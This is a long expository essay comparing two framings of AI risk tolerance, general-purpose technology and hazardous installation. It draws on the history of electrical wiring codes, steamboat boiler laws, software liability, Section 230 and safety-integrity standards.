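# General-Purpose Technology or Hazardous Installation: Two Framings of AI Risk Tolerance

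## What a risk tolerance is, and the two ways of classifying AI

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a regulator, company or society will accept from an activity, stated in numbers or in words. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as the kind of limit that artificial intelligence lacks. People who argue about how much AI risk is acceptable tend to start by comparing AI with something older. Some choose electricity, software or the internet, which spread without anyone first setting a numerical limit on the risk. Others choose a nuclear or chemical plant, whose operators must show that the site is safe before they run it.

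How regulators classify an AI model affects what its developer must do before releasing it. For example, a company might train a model that writes software, drafts contracts, answers medical questions and can guide a competent user through laboratory work in biology. If regulators treat the model as a general-purpose technology, the company can release it and fix problems as they appear. If it gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug, the company patches it, the patient can sue, and the agencies that already regulate medicine and consumer goods handle the case. If regulators treat the model as a hazardous installation, the company must show an inspector before release, or before training under stricter versions, that the chance of the model helping someone start an epidemic is below a stated limit. If the company can't show this, it can't release the model, even for uses such as drafting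 contracts.

### Risk to one person and risk to a crowd

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the yearly chance of an accident by the chance that the accident would kill that person. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a toxic release each year, and a release would kill one in ten of the people living at its fence, then each of those people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by a release each year.

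Societal risk is the yearly probability of accidents that kill at least N people. Engineers usually plot it against N, on what they call an FN curve. Two towns can have the same individual risk but very different societal risk. Suppose each has 10,000 people, and everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed in an accident each year. In the first town, small, unconnected accidents kill about one resident a century. In the second, the whole risk comes from a storage tank that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding and killing everyone. The average number of deaths per year is also the same (0.01), but at N = 10,000 the first town's curve is practically zero and the second's is one in a million. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that Dutch regulators limit societal risk as well as individual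 risk because a low risk to each person still allows a single accident that kills a great many.

The number of people exposed also matters. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would kill one person a century on average, and ten million would kill a hundred people a year, although each driver's risk is the same in both cases.

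Both effects appear in the AI model above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use it and that its bad advice kills each of them with a probability of one in ten million a year, which makes ten deaths a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to kill 10,000 people, which also averages ten deaths a year. The bad advice leaves victims, complaints and a pattern that the company can find and fix, while the other danger leaves nothing to examine in 999 years out of 1,000. People who think of AI as a product tend to have the bad advice in mind, and people who think of it as a hazardous plant tend to have the 10,000 deaths in mind, so they can agree on every number and still want different laws.

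### Before the harm and after it

Ex ante control acts before harm occurs, through licences and safety demonstrations. Ex post control acts afterwards, through liability, recalls and prosecutions.

Economists often justify ex ante control with arithmetic like this. A firm knows of a flaw that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing £2 billion of damage, and a repair costs £10 million. The expected damage is £20 million, so a firm that expects to pay for all of it will make the repair without any inspector. But if the firm owns only £500 million, a court can take no more than that. Its expected loss falls to £5 million, and it does better to leave the flaw alone. Liability therefore gives a firm no incentive to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for. Ex ante control has drawbacks too, since every harmless applicant has to go through the same procedure as the dangerous ones, and the regulator has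 to guess at hazards that nobody has yet seen.

Countries can combine the two approaches. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lets most employers decide how to meet a general legal duty, then inspects, investigates and prosecutes. Its cases led to over 300 convictions in 2024/25. Employers need HSE's consent before starting certain activities that could create a high risk and that worry society. HSE enforces both the general duty and the consent requirement under the same Act.

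### The three bands

When safety regulators set a tolerance, they rarely draw just one line between allowed and forbidden. British regulators use a scheme with three bands, and its classic statement is HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), first published in 1988. HSE began by distinguishing between accepting and tolerating a risk. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

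Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and the regulator refuses them in ordinary circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable and so small that the regulator need not press for improvements. The tolerable band lies between them, and an activity in it may go ahead only if the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE attached yearly probabilities of death to the boundaries, with different ones for workers and the public.

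ALARP legally requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a valve would avert harm worth £1 million over the life of a plant, an ordinary cost-benefit test would have the operator pay up to £1 million for it. For high risks, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from a factor of ten, which would make the valve compulsory up to about £10 million (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). ONR has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and judges case by case.

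People who apply the scheme to AI often take only the numbers and leave out other important parts. An operator whose risk is below the top boundary must still look for reasonable improvements. British law imposes no general duty to make a risk tolerable in this sense. ONR treats the bands as policy that guides where its inspectors focus, whereas the duty to do what is reasonably practicable is law and applies in every band. The scheme is still in use, and HSE says its principles have not changed.

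Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually set capability thresholds instead. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company adds certain safeguards. Crossing such a threshold shows that a harm has become possible, but not how likely it is, which depends on who is trying to cause it. Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company uses the latest models as its baseline, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

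Campos and colleagues would rather have developers state a risk tolerance outright. They point out that a company that declines to do so still sets one when it decides how many safeguards are enough, without making clear what that tolerance is. One of their illustrations is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit for ten years, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65%.

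### An economic category and a safety category

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in the 1990s. They defined it by three features, none of which concerns danger. The technology spreads into most sectors of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts its users to make further inventions of their own, as factory owners did when they redesigned their buildings around the electric motor.

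A hazardous installation is a site that could kill many people in one accident and that needs approval or a safety demonstration before it operates. Official definitions depend on the substances present at the site. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term for fixed sites where hazardous substances are present in such a form and quantity that a chemical accident might happen. Under the ILO's *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993), a treaty of the UN's labour agency, each country lists dangerous substances with a threshold quantity for each. A site that holds more than the threshold is a "major hazard installation", however useful the substance is and however many industries buy it, and its operator must give the authorities a written safety report.

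The first category is economic and the second is about safety, so one thing can belong to both. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, and some of it is generated in nuclear power stations, which are hazardous installations. Dutch planners apply their rules for major industrial hazards to stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, though the cars that fill up there are ordinary consumer goods. AI can therefore be a general-purpose technology even if part of it is a major hazard, and the fact that some model could help kill thousands of people would not show that all of AI should require a licence. The hazardous part might be one model, one laboratory or one use.

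People who classify AI as a hazardous installation are claiming that it shares the property that justifies the category, the potential for mass death from one event. An AI model isn't literally a hazardous installation, because it contains no hazardous substance and has no fixed location. The OECD's principles mostly stop applying to a chemical once it is on a lorry, and a model that anybody can download is much like a chemical in transit.

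### How the comparison becomes an argument

Each camp is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to which one assigns a new case in order to predict it or set a standard for it. This choice can affect the result more than anything else. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where it says it would be meaningless to put the risk of death at one in twenty million by averaging over the whole nation. In a country of some 57 million people, that average means about three deaths a year. If 6,000 people fly, the same three deaths give each of them a risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is ten thousand times higher. People who fly are clearly the right class for hang-gliding, but a new AI model has no such obvious class.

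From a reference class to a rule, the reasoning runs in three steps:

1. AI is like X.
2. Society held X to standard S.
3. So society should hold AI to standard S.

If AI is classified with electricity, no numerical risk limit is set in advance, which is roughly the position of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Classifying it with nuclear plants means it must be shown to be safe first, which others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want for the most capable systems. Campos and colleagues use a milder version, in which any significant departure from the risk tolerances of other industries must be justified, for instance by a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This only shifts the burden of proof, but who bears it depends on which industries are chosen for comparison. Campos and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear power. Had they started from software,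 anyone who wanted a limit would have to justify it.

The likeness is the obvious thing to challenge. Any two things are alike in some respect, so the likeness has to be in whatever S was meant to deal with. AI resembles electricity in its breadth, but breadth has no bearing on the worst thing a single release could do. Around 1990, electricity in the home killed about 40 people a year in Britain, one at a time. The comparison with hazardous installations has limits too. HSE estimates individual risk for a person who lives within a certain distance of a plant, allowing for the weather and whether that person is indoors. Distance and weather don't determine who is at risk from an AI model. A model may be comparable to a reactor in its possible death toll, but the method for checking compliance can't be applied to AI without a great deal of new work, if at all.

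The claim about X's history can be false, or true of less than it seems. British nuclear sites need a licence under an Act of 1965, but HSE first published its guidelines on tolerable risk in 1988, after a public inquiry had asked for them. A campaigner who cites nuclear power in support of both approval in advance and published risk bands is therefore treating two developments more than twenty years apart as one. ONR also does not use its bands for sabotage or theft. It considers that the behaviour of an intelligent adversary does not lend itself to numerical estimates in the way that many safety problems do, so it makes qualitative judgements instead. A good part of what people fear from AI is deliberate misuse, for which nuclear regulation provides no numerical limits.

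Some engineers openly infer what risks society ought to accept from the risks it has accepted in the past. The Dutch advisers who worked on standards for flood defences assumed that past accident rates reflect what society finds acceptable, an approach known as revealed preference. Their formula, as TU Delft presents it, limits individual risk to β × 1 in 10,000 per year, where β depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much people benefit from it. β is 100 for mountain climbing and 0.01 for a factory that brings its neighbours no benefit, so a climber may run ten thousand times the risk of someone who lives beside the factory. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot resembles the climber, while someone who dies in an epidemic that the chatbot helped to start resembles the neighbour, so accident statistics can't provide a single β for the underlying model.

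The underlying assumption is also doubtful. Past accident rates reflect what people wanted only if those people knew the risks and had some say in them, and many didn't. HSE expressly declined to apply the nuclear limits unchanged to every other industry, reasoning that some risks are more readily tolerable than others. The Dutch were less careful and later applied the societal risk limit they had developed for petroleum gas stations to every major hazard site, although, as Jonkman and colleagues note, the cost of making a site safer varies considerably by type.

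## Electricity and steam power

People who classify AI with electricity usually assume that society let electricity spread before dealing with its dangers. New York in the 1880s fits that picture about as well as anywhere. The city's first electric lights were arc lamps, which ran on thousands of volts and were too harsh for most rooms but good for streets. By 1886 more than 1,500 of them lit the streets, according to the City University of New York. Most companies hung their wires overhead because poles cost much less than trenches. The insulation decayed in the weather, live wires touched telegraph lines, and people died.

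Nobody kept a complete count of deaths from electric lighting wires. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reported that a New York correspondent had searched the official records and found that the wires had killed 116 people in the United States in nine years, including 25 in New York City in the last two. Experts put the true total at about 200. *The Electrician*, a trade paper, called the numbers much exaggerated and accused interested parties of spreading alarm.

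Thomas Edison was the best-known interested party. His company sold low-voltage direct current, and rivals led by George Westinghouse were taking its customers with high-voltage alternating current, which needed less copper and could be sent further from the power station. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison asked for a legal limit of 600 or 700 volts on direct current and said he would like to ban alternating current entirely. He modeled his proposal on the regulation of steam boilers, whose pressure New York already limited and inspected. He argued that burying the wires would not make them safe, just as putting a nitroglycerine factory underground would not make it safe.

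In November 1889 Harold Brown, an engineer who campaigned against alternating current with help from Edison's company, wrote to Edison that the city's Health Department had recommended a maximum of 260 volts for alternating current (*Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*). That limit, applied everywhere, would have prevented the modern grid. Sending the same power at 260 volts instead of 2,000 takes nearly eight times the current. Heat loss in a given wire grows with the square of the current, so it would be about 59 times as great. Transmission lines now run at hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage before it reaches a house. A maximum of 260 volts is reasonable for a wall socket, but the limit would have applied to the whole system.

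Even in New York, companies needed the city's consent to string wires and had to follow its regulations under a state law of 1879, according to *West Side Electric Co. v. Consolidated Telegraph & Electrical Subway Co.* In 1884 the legislature ordered wires in the largest cities underground. A year later it required companies to file maps and plans with a special board before building conduits, a law the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *People ex rel. New York Electric Lines Company v. Squire* (1892). But in October 1889 the mayor was still complaining that the companies were burying their wires too slowly, and Edison remarked that nobody seemed to know who had the authority to act.

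Edison thought that the English handled electrical safety better. Under Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, companies supplied electricity to the public under a licence, an order or a special Act of Parliament. Section 6 let the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, make safety regulations that were as binding as the terms of that permission. Parliament passed the Act in the same year that Edison opened his first central power station in Manhattan, so British electricity was under ex ante control almost from the beginning.

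Electricity supply in Britain also grew slowly. By February 1888 the government had granted 74 orders and seven licences, and a member of the House of Commons asked why there had been so little progress. The 1882 Act discouraged investors by letting local authorities buy out a company after 21 years, so in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Safety rules may also have slowed growth. At an American meeting in 1896, one speaker complained that the Board of Trade had made its London rules so conservative that business stalled. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a history of the American wiring code, quotes the remark from the minutes. American factories faced no buyout clause but still took decades to electrify, which the economic historian Paul David attributed largely to the cost of redesigning them.

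### Fire insurers and the wiring code

In the United States, insurers did much of what the Board of Trade did in Britain. In a May 1881 letter, reprinted in the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year, New England had had at least 23 electrical fires.

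The insurers, who could refuse cover but weren't a public authority, adopted their own standard in October 1881, the year before Edison's station opened. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* required each wire to have 50% more conductivity than its lamps needed. Wires for arc lamps had to run at least eight inches apart, and each building that drew power from outside needed a shut-off at the point of entry. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission and submit a list of the lamps, an electrician's estimate of the current and a three-foot sample of the wire.

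Manufacturers and insurers spent the next sixteen years trying to agree on one set of rules. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules (1896) describe a meeting in 1890 between fourteen insurance organisations and the Edison, Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston companies. The group produced a code but never met again, and the insurers kept changing the rules without the electrical companies. By 1896 the country had five incompatible codes. The power companies wanted stable rules, and the president of their association told the conference that members often had to throw out stock because a rule had changed.

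Fires kept breaking out in the decorations of the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, and the organisers brought in William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston. In 1894 he founded what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. He also attended the 1896 conference that drafted the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* (1897). The draft went to 1,200 reviewers in America and Europe. By 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, were advising their members to write the code into every wiring contract and to use only fittings from an approved list that the insurers revised every quarter.

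In 1899, electric light was therefore subject to considerable control in advance. A mill owner's plans and fittings had to satisfy the insurer, and the company that ran wires down the street needed the city's consent. But nobody had to show that electricity would kill fewer than a given number of people a year, or that it was safe as a whole before it went on sale. Edison and the Health Department wanted voltage limits, but neither attached a probability of death to them. The code's drafters based its rules on practices that had already gone wrong. One of them, W. J. Jenks, wanted the rules to be short, "a statement of what must not be done".

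Electricity faced no numerical risk limit in advance, but it did not spread unregulated. It is less clear whether the insurers' method would work for AI. Insurers wrote good wiring rules because they paid for the fires, and because the fires came quickly and were small enough to pay for. Earley notes that the mutual insurers had electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills they covered, which gave them plenty to learn from. Insurers could learn from AI's everyday mistakes in the same way, but not from an epidemic that a model helped to start.

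### The risk that people live with

About 40 people a year died from electricity in British homes around 1990. In a population of 57 million, that is an individual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million a year. HSE treats risks below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, so household electricity falls just inside that band.

In New York in the late 1880s, 25 deaths in two years among about 1.5 million residents amounted to an annual risk of roughly 1 in 120,000, about twelve times the British figure. The comparison is rough, because the British figure excludes people killed at work and any harm from generating the power, while most of the New York dead, by Edison's account, worked for the electric and telegraph companies. Linemen therefore ran a far higher risk than the New York average, and everyone else a lower one. Hardly any New Yorkers had electricity at home yet, so the risk per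 unit of electricity used was much higher than the average suggests.

The risk of 1 in 1.4 million is what remained after a century of codes, better insulation and better switches. No regulator chose it as a target. People put up with it because they want electricity, and a campaigner could fairly say that society now tolerates this risk in the home. That does not mean anyone in 1881 would have agreed to the number or known how to check it. The number also sets no limit on societal risk.

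### Steam boilers

Steam was also a general-purpose technology, used to pump out mines and drive mills, locomotives and ships. Much of its danger came from one component, the boiler, which could burst and kill everyone nearby. American riverboats had the worst reputation. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites one historian's estimate that boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

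The federal government paid for research before it regulated. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, whose experimenters blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Only 500 copies of their report were published separately, and people on the rivers kept arguing about the causes for another decade.

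In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. By July the U.S. Congress had passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required steamboat owners to have a licence and a boiler inspection every six months. Under the Act, any explosion was evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. The Act combined strict ex ante and ex post control on paper, but according to Langlois and colleagues, the inspectors had no criteria to apply and depended on five-dollar fees from the owners for their income. Few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing.

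Congress tried again in 1852. Inspectors now had to test every passenger steamer's boilers before use and once a year afterwards by filling them with water under pressure, and a steamer without a satisfactory inspection couldn't get its papers. Congress set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard design, which was 42 inches across and made of iron a quarter of an inch thick. The test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure. Inspectors rated other boilers by their strength relative to the standard one. The stress in a cylinder's wall is proportional to pressure times diameter divided by thickness, so a boiler 63 inches across made of the same quarter-inch iron would be rated at about 73 pounds. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed the test usually leaked or split instead of exploding.

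Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of the two laws on the western rivers using deaths per person-mile of passenger and crew travel. At the 1830 rate, the worst in their data, somebody travelling 1,000 miles had about a 1 in 900 chance of dying in a boiler explosion. Averaging their yearly rates gives a risk for the same distance of about 1 in 10,000 in the eight years up to 1852 and about 1 in 36,000 in the eight years after. They detected no effect from the 1838 law. After 1852, explosions per person-mile were a little over a third of the rate that the earlier trend predicted. This effect disappeared when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the date of the law, which makes coincidence less likely.

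The history of steamboats gives some support to both sides of the AI argument. Steamboats were getting safer per mile long before any inspector could stop them, because of better iron, better gauges and more experienced crews, and Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research may have done more good than federal rules. On the other hand, the 1852 law, which included a proper test, appears to have cut explosions by more than half. Some of that drop may be due to a pump that came into wide use just before the law and kept boilers supplied with water at the dock, where most explosions happened.

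The death counts are also uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number must include deaths on other waters or from other kinds of accident, or be exaggerated.

On land, controls came later, mostly from states and insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Maryland had inspectors test stationary boilers of three horsepower or more every year, using size as a simple threshold for inspection. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote detailed boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adopted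 a national boiler code, which many states and cities later put into law.

None of these measures required anybody to justify steam power. A manufacturer could use an engine for any purpose, and the inspector checked only the boiler. Boilers are therefore a better precedent than electricity or nuclear power for someone who wants strict rules for the most dangerous AI models and none for ordinary applications. But boiler inspectors had a gauge to read and a cheap test that safely pushed the boiler past its working limit. Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, but they have no agreed equivalent of 110 pounds per square inch, and a model that passes may still do something dangerous when a user finds a new way to prompt it.

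### Electricity as a public utility

Electricity also has a regulatory history that concerns monopoly more than accidents. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electric companies' rates, and most other states followed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he could see a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman starts from that remark and examines what it would mean to regulate AI as a utility. In America, public utility law has also covered railways, telephones, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths.

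According to Sitaraman, there was never a strict test for what counted as a utility. Judges and legislators reasoned by family resemblance. Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities, and services that customers can't stock up on or resell. Competition among them is usually weak because one or a few firms can serve the whole market most cheaply, the service gains value as more people join, or customers find it hard to switch. Regulators have used utility law to keep prices fair, stop companies from favouring some customers over others, and extend service to everyone. Some of the law's goals involve building an industry faster, and Sitaraman stresses that it needn't be hostile to innovation.

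Sitaraman says the two big questions for AI are which layers of the industry need this treatment and which tools suit each layer. He made an earlier version of the case with Tejas Narechania in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argued that critical layers of the industry were already highly concentrated, and that monopoly there could harm users and national security as well as competition. In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali, another member of Sitaraman's policy centre, divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He is most worried about the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the market. A non-discrimination rule there would stop a cloud company from giving its own AI models priority over rivals for scarce chips. Structural separation would go further and stop it from owning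 both a cloud business and an AI model business.

Utility law seems to suit cloud computing better than AI models. A company that rents out computing power sells a service and can cut a customer off, as an electric company can. But once someone has downloaded a model and runs it on their own machine, the developer can no longer raise the price or refuse to serve them. Such a model is closer to a good than a service, and it is a poor candidate for utility law under Sitaraman's own description of utilities.

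People who want AI left largely alone until it causes harm cite electricity as a precedent, and so do people who want the state to control AI prices and access. Both uses are fair, because governments have treated electric companies both ways at different times. However, Sitaraman doesn't list preventing accidents among the goals of utility law. An AI company regulated as a utility could charge fair prices, serve every customer equally and still sell a model that helps one of them make a weapon.

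## Software and the internet

Unlike electric companies, which needed a city's consent to string wires, most software companies have never needed anyone's consent to sell a program, and in the United States they have seldom paid for the damage when a program failed. This came about through contract terms, court decisions, one section of a 1996 Act and a White House policy paper, without any legislature planning it.

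### Licence terms

American states regulate sales of goods under versions of the Uniform Commercial Code. The Code implies certain promises in a sale, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but it lets the seller disclaim them in writing. In most cases, courts applied the Code to software too. In 1985 one commentator expected it to protect software buyers, not to limit manufacturers' liability. According to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, manufacturers ended up using it to limit their liability. Other early commentators feared catastrophic lawsuits against software companies, but Lawfare's *Bad Code* recounts how courts have let vendors disclaim almost all liability for defects.

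The building contractor Mortenson used a program made by Timberline Software to bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already sent a newer version to some other customers with the same problem. In 2000, Washington State's Supreme Court still held Mortenson to the software licence, which limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program.

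There is a reasonable case for such clauses. The seller of a cheap program can't know whether a buyer will use it for a shopping list or a hospital bid, and without a cap on liability it would have to charge the first buyer for the risks of the second. Some vendors also disclaimed particular uses. In the 1990s, licences for the programming language Java warned that it was not meant for controlling nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation or life-support machines.

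### Whether software is a product

A licence binds only the people who agree to it. A bystander, or a buyer with a physical injury, can sue under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. American courts put two obstacles in the way of such claims against software companies.

Under the first, the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, usually has to rely on the contract, according to FindLaw's article for vendors' lawyers, *Avoiding tort claims for defective hardware & software*. The contract typically disclaims liability, so the buyer gets nothing. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) finds that existing law still does not generally make developers compensate people for economic harm from bad code.

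The second obstacle is the definition of a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other items, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them similarly. The defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2022) notes that its drafters found no cases that settled whether software is a product. They did find a remark in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) that it might be. In that case, mushroom pickers who had trusted an encyclopedia of mushrooms became seriously ill and sued the publisher. The court refused to treat the contents of a book as a product, because strict liability might deter people from publishing ideas. Bexis (2023) describes *Winter* as the most widely followed decision on the point.

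Later courts also gave more mundane reasons. Software is intangible, companies usually license it instead of selling it, and its failures look more like bad service than bad manufacturing, according to Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks*. Courts applied these reasons even when somebody had died. In a case summarised by the American Law Institute, a woman sued over the program that New Jersey judges used to assess whether a defendant was safe to release before trial, alleging that a man released under that system had murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the program was not a product.

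Some judges have since ruled differently. In 2024 a federal court in Florida allowed a strict liability claim against the dating app Grindr to proceed, after looking at how the company designed, marketed and made money from the app. Bexis (2025) compares this decision with narrower rulings about single features. In 2025 another Florida judge allowed product claims against Character.AI, an app for conversing with AI characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats that ruling as a sign of a wider shift. Both early rulings let the cases continue without deciding whether the apps were defective.

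### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for users' posts accusing a brokerage of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. An earlier court had cleared its rival CompuServe, which didn't moderate. Companies therefore faced less legal risk if they left everything up. Congress wanted to remove that disincentive to moderate and to keep the internet largely free of regulation.

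Courts read the protection broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected Kenneth Zeran's suit against America Online, where a prankster had posted his phone number under advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had received many threats and had told the company about the posts, but the court held that the protection applied even when a company had been notified.

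Section 230 does not cover a company's own mistakes, such as a bug in a word processor. Sanchez (2026) argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the law does not bar product liability claims against internet companies. An AI company whose model writes harmful text has a weaker case for Section 230 protection than a site that hosts other people's posts.

The *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997, extended the light approach to online trade. It called for the private sector to lead, for industry to regulate itself where appropriate, and for governments to avoid new restrictions. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". On liability, the administration favoured contract terms that let the parties choose their own rules. President Clinton directed federal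 agencies to follow the principles, as the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, called the Framework a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

The administration's reasons were practical and concerned commerce. It expected technology to change so fast that regulations would be out of date before they took effect, and it worried that other countries were already planning licences and price controls for internet providers. It also conceded that markets and self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments in the long run. Neither Section 230 nor the Framework rested on an estimate of how many people the internet might kill, so they aren't evidence that society once knowingly accepted such a risk.

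### Software that can kill

Strict advance standards for software in aircraft, reactors and medical devices appeared in the same years. In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, such as one that shuts down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a band of failure rates. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability of failing when needed. For one that acts more often or runs continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

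| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers work out the level from the hazard. Suppose the pressure in a vessel gets too high once every 10 years, and would kill a worker if the shutdown system failed. If the owner will tolerate such a death no more than once in 50,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is level 3. If the same vessel were in a remote yard where a worker is nearby only a twentieth of the time, the system could fail once in every 250 times, which is level 2, even if its code were identical.

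Regulators also inferred aviation's tolerance of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from past accidents. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from all causes. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the rate for aircraft systems equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

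Nobody can confirm such a figure for software by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software also doesn't wear out like a valve. Its errors are in the design from the start and appear when certain inputs trigger them. Aviation authorities therefore apply the number to the aircraft system and judge the software by how its developers wrote and checked it. The standard they accept for this, DO-178C, has five levels. At the top level, which covers flight-control code whose failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must test every condition that can change a decision in the program. Code whose failure has no effect on safety falls in the bottom level and faces no requirements. The international standard for classifying control functions in nuclear plants is similarly cautious, and suggests claiming no better than about one failure per 10,000 demands for a single software-based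 system.

Medical devices show how the same software error can have different consequences. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but separate hardware circuits blocked the beam, so the error did little more than blow fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Developers of medical software now commonly use the standard IEC 62304, which sorts software into three classes by the worst injury it could cause.

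These regimes depend on someone rating the hazard correctly in advance. Boeing rated a false activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as less than catastrophic, and the system relied on one sensor at a time. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Regulating by use suits much of AI. A hospital that builds a model into a radiation machine can meet the medical standard, while a shop that uses the same model to write advertisements doesn't have to. But this approach needs an operator who declares the use, as an airline does when it tells the regulator that it wants to fly an aircraft. Someone who wants help with a weapon tells nobody, and the developer of a general-purpose model releases it before anyone has chosen a use.

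### The European Union's two new laws

European law now regulates ordinary software more like other goods. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its recitals justify these requirements by the costs that insecure products impose on users and society. Manufacturers often fail to supply updates, and buyers can't tell which products are secure.

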